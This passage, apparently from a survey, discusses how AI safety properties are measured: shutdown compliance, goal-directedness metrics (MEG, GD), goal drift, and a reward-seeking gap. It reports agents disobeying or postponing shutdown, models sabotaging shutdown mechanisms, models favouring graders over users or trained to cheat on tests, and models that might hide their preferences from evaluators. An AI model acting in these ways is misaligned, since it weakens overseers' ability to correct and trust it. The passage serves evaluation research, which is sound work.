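| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 disobeyed far more often than DeepSeek without the signature check, but with the check it always obeyed, while DeepSeek still sometimes disobeyed. An agent that can't tell who sent a request has to risk either obeying an unauthorized request or refusing an authorized one. Which result matters to a buyer depends on whether the buyer's system will include a signature check.

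The models' ranking also depends on the task. DeepSeek did worse than Qwen on SWE-bench, another set of programming tasks (3.6% against 0.9%), but better on Terminal-Bench. The scoring rule also affects the figures, because postponing a shutdown counts as disobeying. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 18.5% of the disobedient responses whose reasons the team classified accepted the request but chose the command for postponing. About 61% of all disobedient responses in those sessions came after the agent had confirmed the signature, so doubts about the sender don't explain most of them.

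The main objection, which Biyani and colleagues raise themselves, is that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. The test covers only part of the first of the four conditions Soares and colleagues list. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's working environment, where the agent could tamper with it, and cite an experiment in which some models did so to finish a task. This change would extend the test to sabotage, but manipulation of people would still need a separate test.

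### Goal-directedness

More goal-directedness can make an agent safer or more dangerous. An agent that gives up halfway through a task is unreliable, while one that pursues its task by any means could do great harm. A measure of goal-directedness is useful for comparing safety only if it specifies the goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. They compare two predictions of each action. One assumes that the system pursues a stated goal with some level of skill β, and the other assumes that it acts at random. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

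MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(action)] − ln(1/n)

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and P_β is the probability that a goal-seeker with skill β would choose the action.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction is also 80%, with an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Predicting that the mouse moves at random gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Changing the units of the goal doesn't change the score.

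Longer tasks allow higher scores. A mouse that makes ten separate choices and gets 80% of them right scores about 1.9, more than the perfect mouse with one choice. MEG can therefore rank systems only in the same environment. It also gives 0.19 to a mouse that makes one choice and avoids the cheese 80% of the time, because that behaviour is as predictable as choosing the cheese 80% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a world of 40 squares, where it fell as behaviour became more random. They warn that MEG may be impractical to compute in complex settings. It also depends on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own outputs, so a language model's score for its own text would reveal little.

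*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or cheese only if there are olives too, and its path through the maze fits all three. Levine adds that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. A drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may have a harmful goal or a map that wrongly labels the road as the customer's address.

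MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as evidence about a chosen set of outcomes, which answers part of the objection. Two people who agree on the maze, the goal and the outcomes to record will get the same score. Without that agreement they can't score how goal-directed the mouse is, and even with it they still can't conclude from the score that the mouse has no other goal.

Poor performance can also mean that a system lacks ability rather than effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this with

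GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the average result the system achieves, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result its abilities allow. Suppose a model has to stack two of three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high, to make the tallest tower. Random pairs average 16 cm. If the model can judge heights well enough to average 17.8 cm but manages only 17, its GD is 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56. A weaker model whose abilities allow only 17 cm scores 1 with the same towers.

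Everitt and colleagues gave eight models tasks like this, with noisy height measurements that the models could repeat any number of times. To estimate R_c, they tested each skill separately and simulated a model that used all its skills fully. They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1.

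Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory fix some of the problems they found in earlier definitions. But it requires tasks that divide neatly into separate skills, and it assumes that models perform as well as they can when researchers test those skills. If the model in the example also measured carelessly in the separate test, its R_c might be 17 cm, and it would score a perfect 1 despite being careless both times.

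Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what distracts a system from its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes. When they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They also trained small programs to decode the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze showing the model's position and the goal. This kind of evidence could help to show whether a model's mistakes come from a wrong map or a wrong goal, but they studied only one model, and they say there is no established method for attributing goals.

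*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) measured how long agents keep to a goal when competing goals appear. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent.

### Whose wishes does a model follow?

A model can pursue a task steadily because its users want it done or because its grader will reward it. The two cases look identical as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They change that belief with the invented documents in their honesty test.

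For most of their tests they used harmless details of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in style f from the first and second copies, the score is

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

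A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over users' preference. The two preferences must conflict because a model told only that the grader likes double quotes might infer that users like them too. For the broken promises, the gap is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one.

To compare four checkpoints of o3, the team trained 36 copies of each, covering three styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gaps in the grader's favour grew during o3's training, while the gaps between the other three changed much less.

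The team also tested their measure on models whose loyalties they knew, which the makers of most safety scores don't do. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, however, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. The team thinks its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That is plausible but hard to tell apart from a fault in the measure.

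A second check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one style feature, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The score depends on the documents, since more convincing ones about the grader would make any model look more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that this can't explain a change between checkpoints given the same documents. That is mostly right, although a later checkpoint might absorb the documents better. They investigated this and other explanations, and none accounted for the rise. Comparisons between companies' models are less reliable. The documents describe OpenAI's leadership, and there is no reason to expect what that leadership wants to affect Kimi, which a different company makes.

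Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people have defined "reward-seeker" too carelessly, and that similar motives carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Their score would detect both, but it can't show which would misbehave when nobody is grading it.

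The method may also stop working. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether it works partly because models haven't learned to distrust such documents, since no developer has yet used the method in training. The team shares the worry that more capable models might notice the inserted beliefs and hide their preferences.

### Definitions without scores and scores without definitions

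Interpretability, honesty and corrigibility each have a formal definition that nobody can apply to a large language model, and usable tests that cover only part of the concept. The same is true of goal-directedness when it is defined by MEG and tested through distraction and drift. However, two other measures of goal-directedness, GD and the reward-seeking gap, have both a formula and results on real models.

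| Property and measure | Exact? | Computable on real systems? | Same meaning across kinds of system? | Tracks real failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: cost of answering questions | yes, for a family of models | no, it can't rank two particular models | yes | unknown |
| Interpretability: how well people predict a model's output | yes, given the people and the cases | yes, for small models | yes, if the systems do the same task | no, people who saw the workings missed more large mistakes |
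| Honesty: causal definition of deception | yes, given a causal model | only in simple settings | yes | yes, if the causal model is right |
| Honesty: contradictions under pressure, broken promises | yes, given the scenarios and scoring rules | yes | only for systems that make statements or promises | only in similar situations |
| Corrigibility: proofs about shutdown | yes | no, only for idealised agents | only for agents that fit the proof's assumptions | only if people notice when to intervene |
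| Corrigibility: shutdown requests obeyed | yes, given the requests and scoring rules | yes | only for agents that can receive requests | misses manipulation and sabotage |
| Goal-directedness: MEG | yes, given a goal and the outcomes to record | only in small environments | yes, in the same environment | unclear, since pursuing a goal isn't a failure |
| Goal-directedness: GD | yes, given a task and its separate skills | yes, for simple tasks | yes, on the same task | unclear, for the same reason |
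| Goal-directedness: reward-seeking gap | yes, given the documents and tests | yes, for anyone who can train the model further | best for stages of one model | partly, it rose in models trained to cheat |
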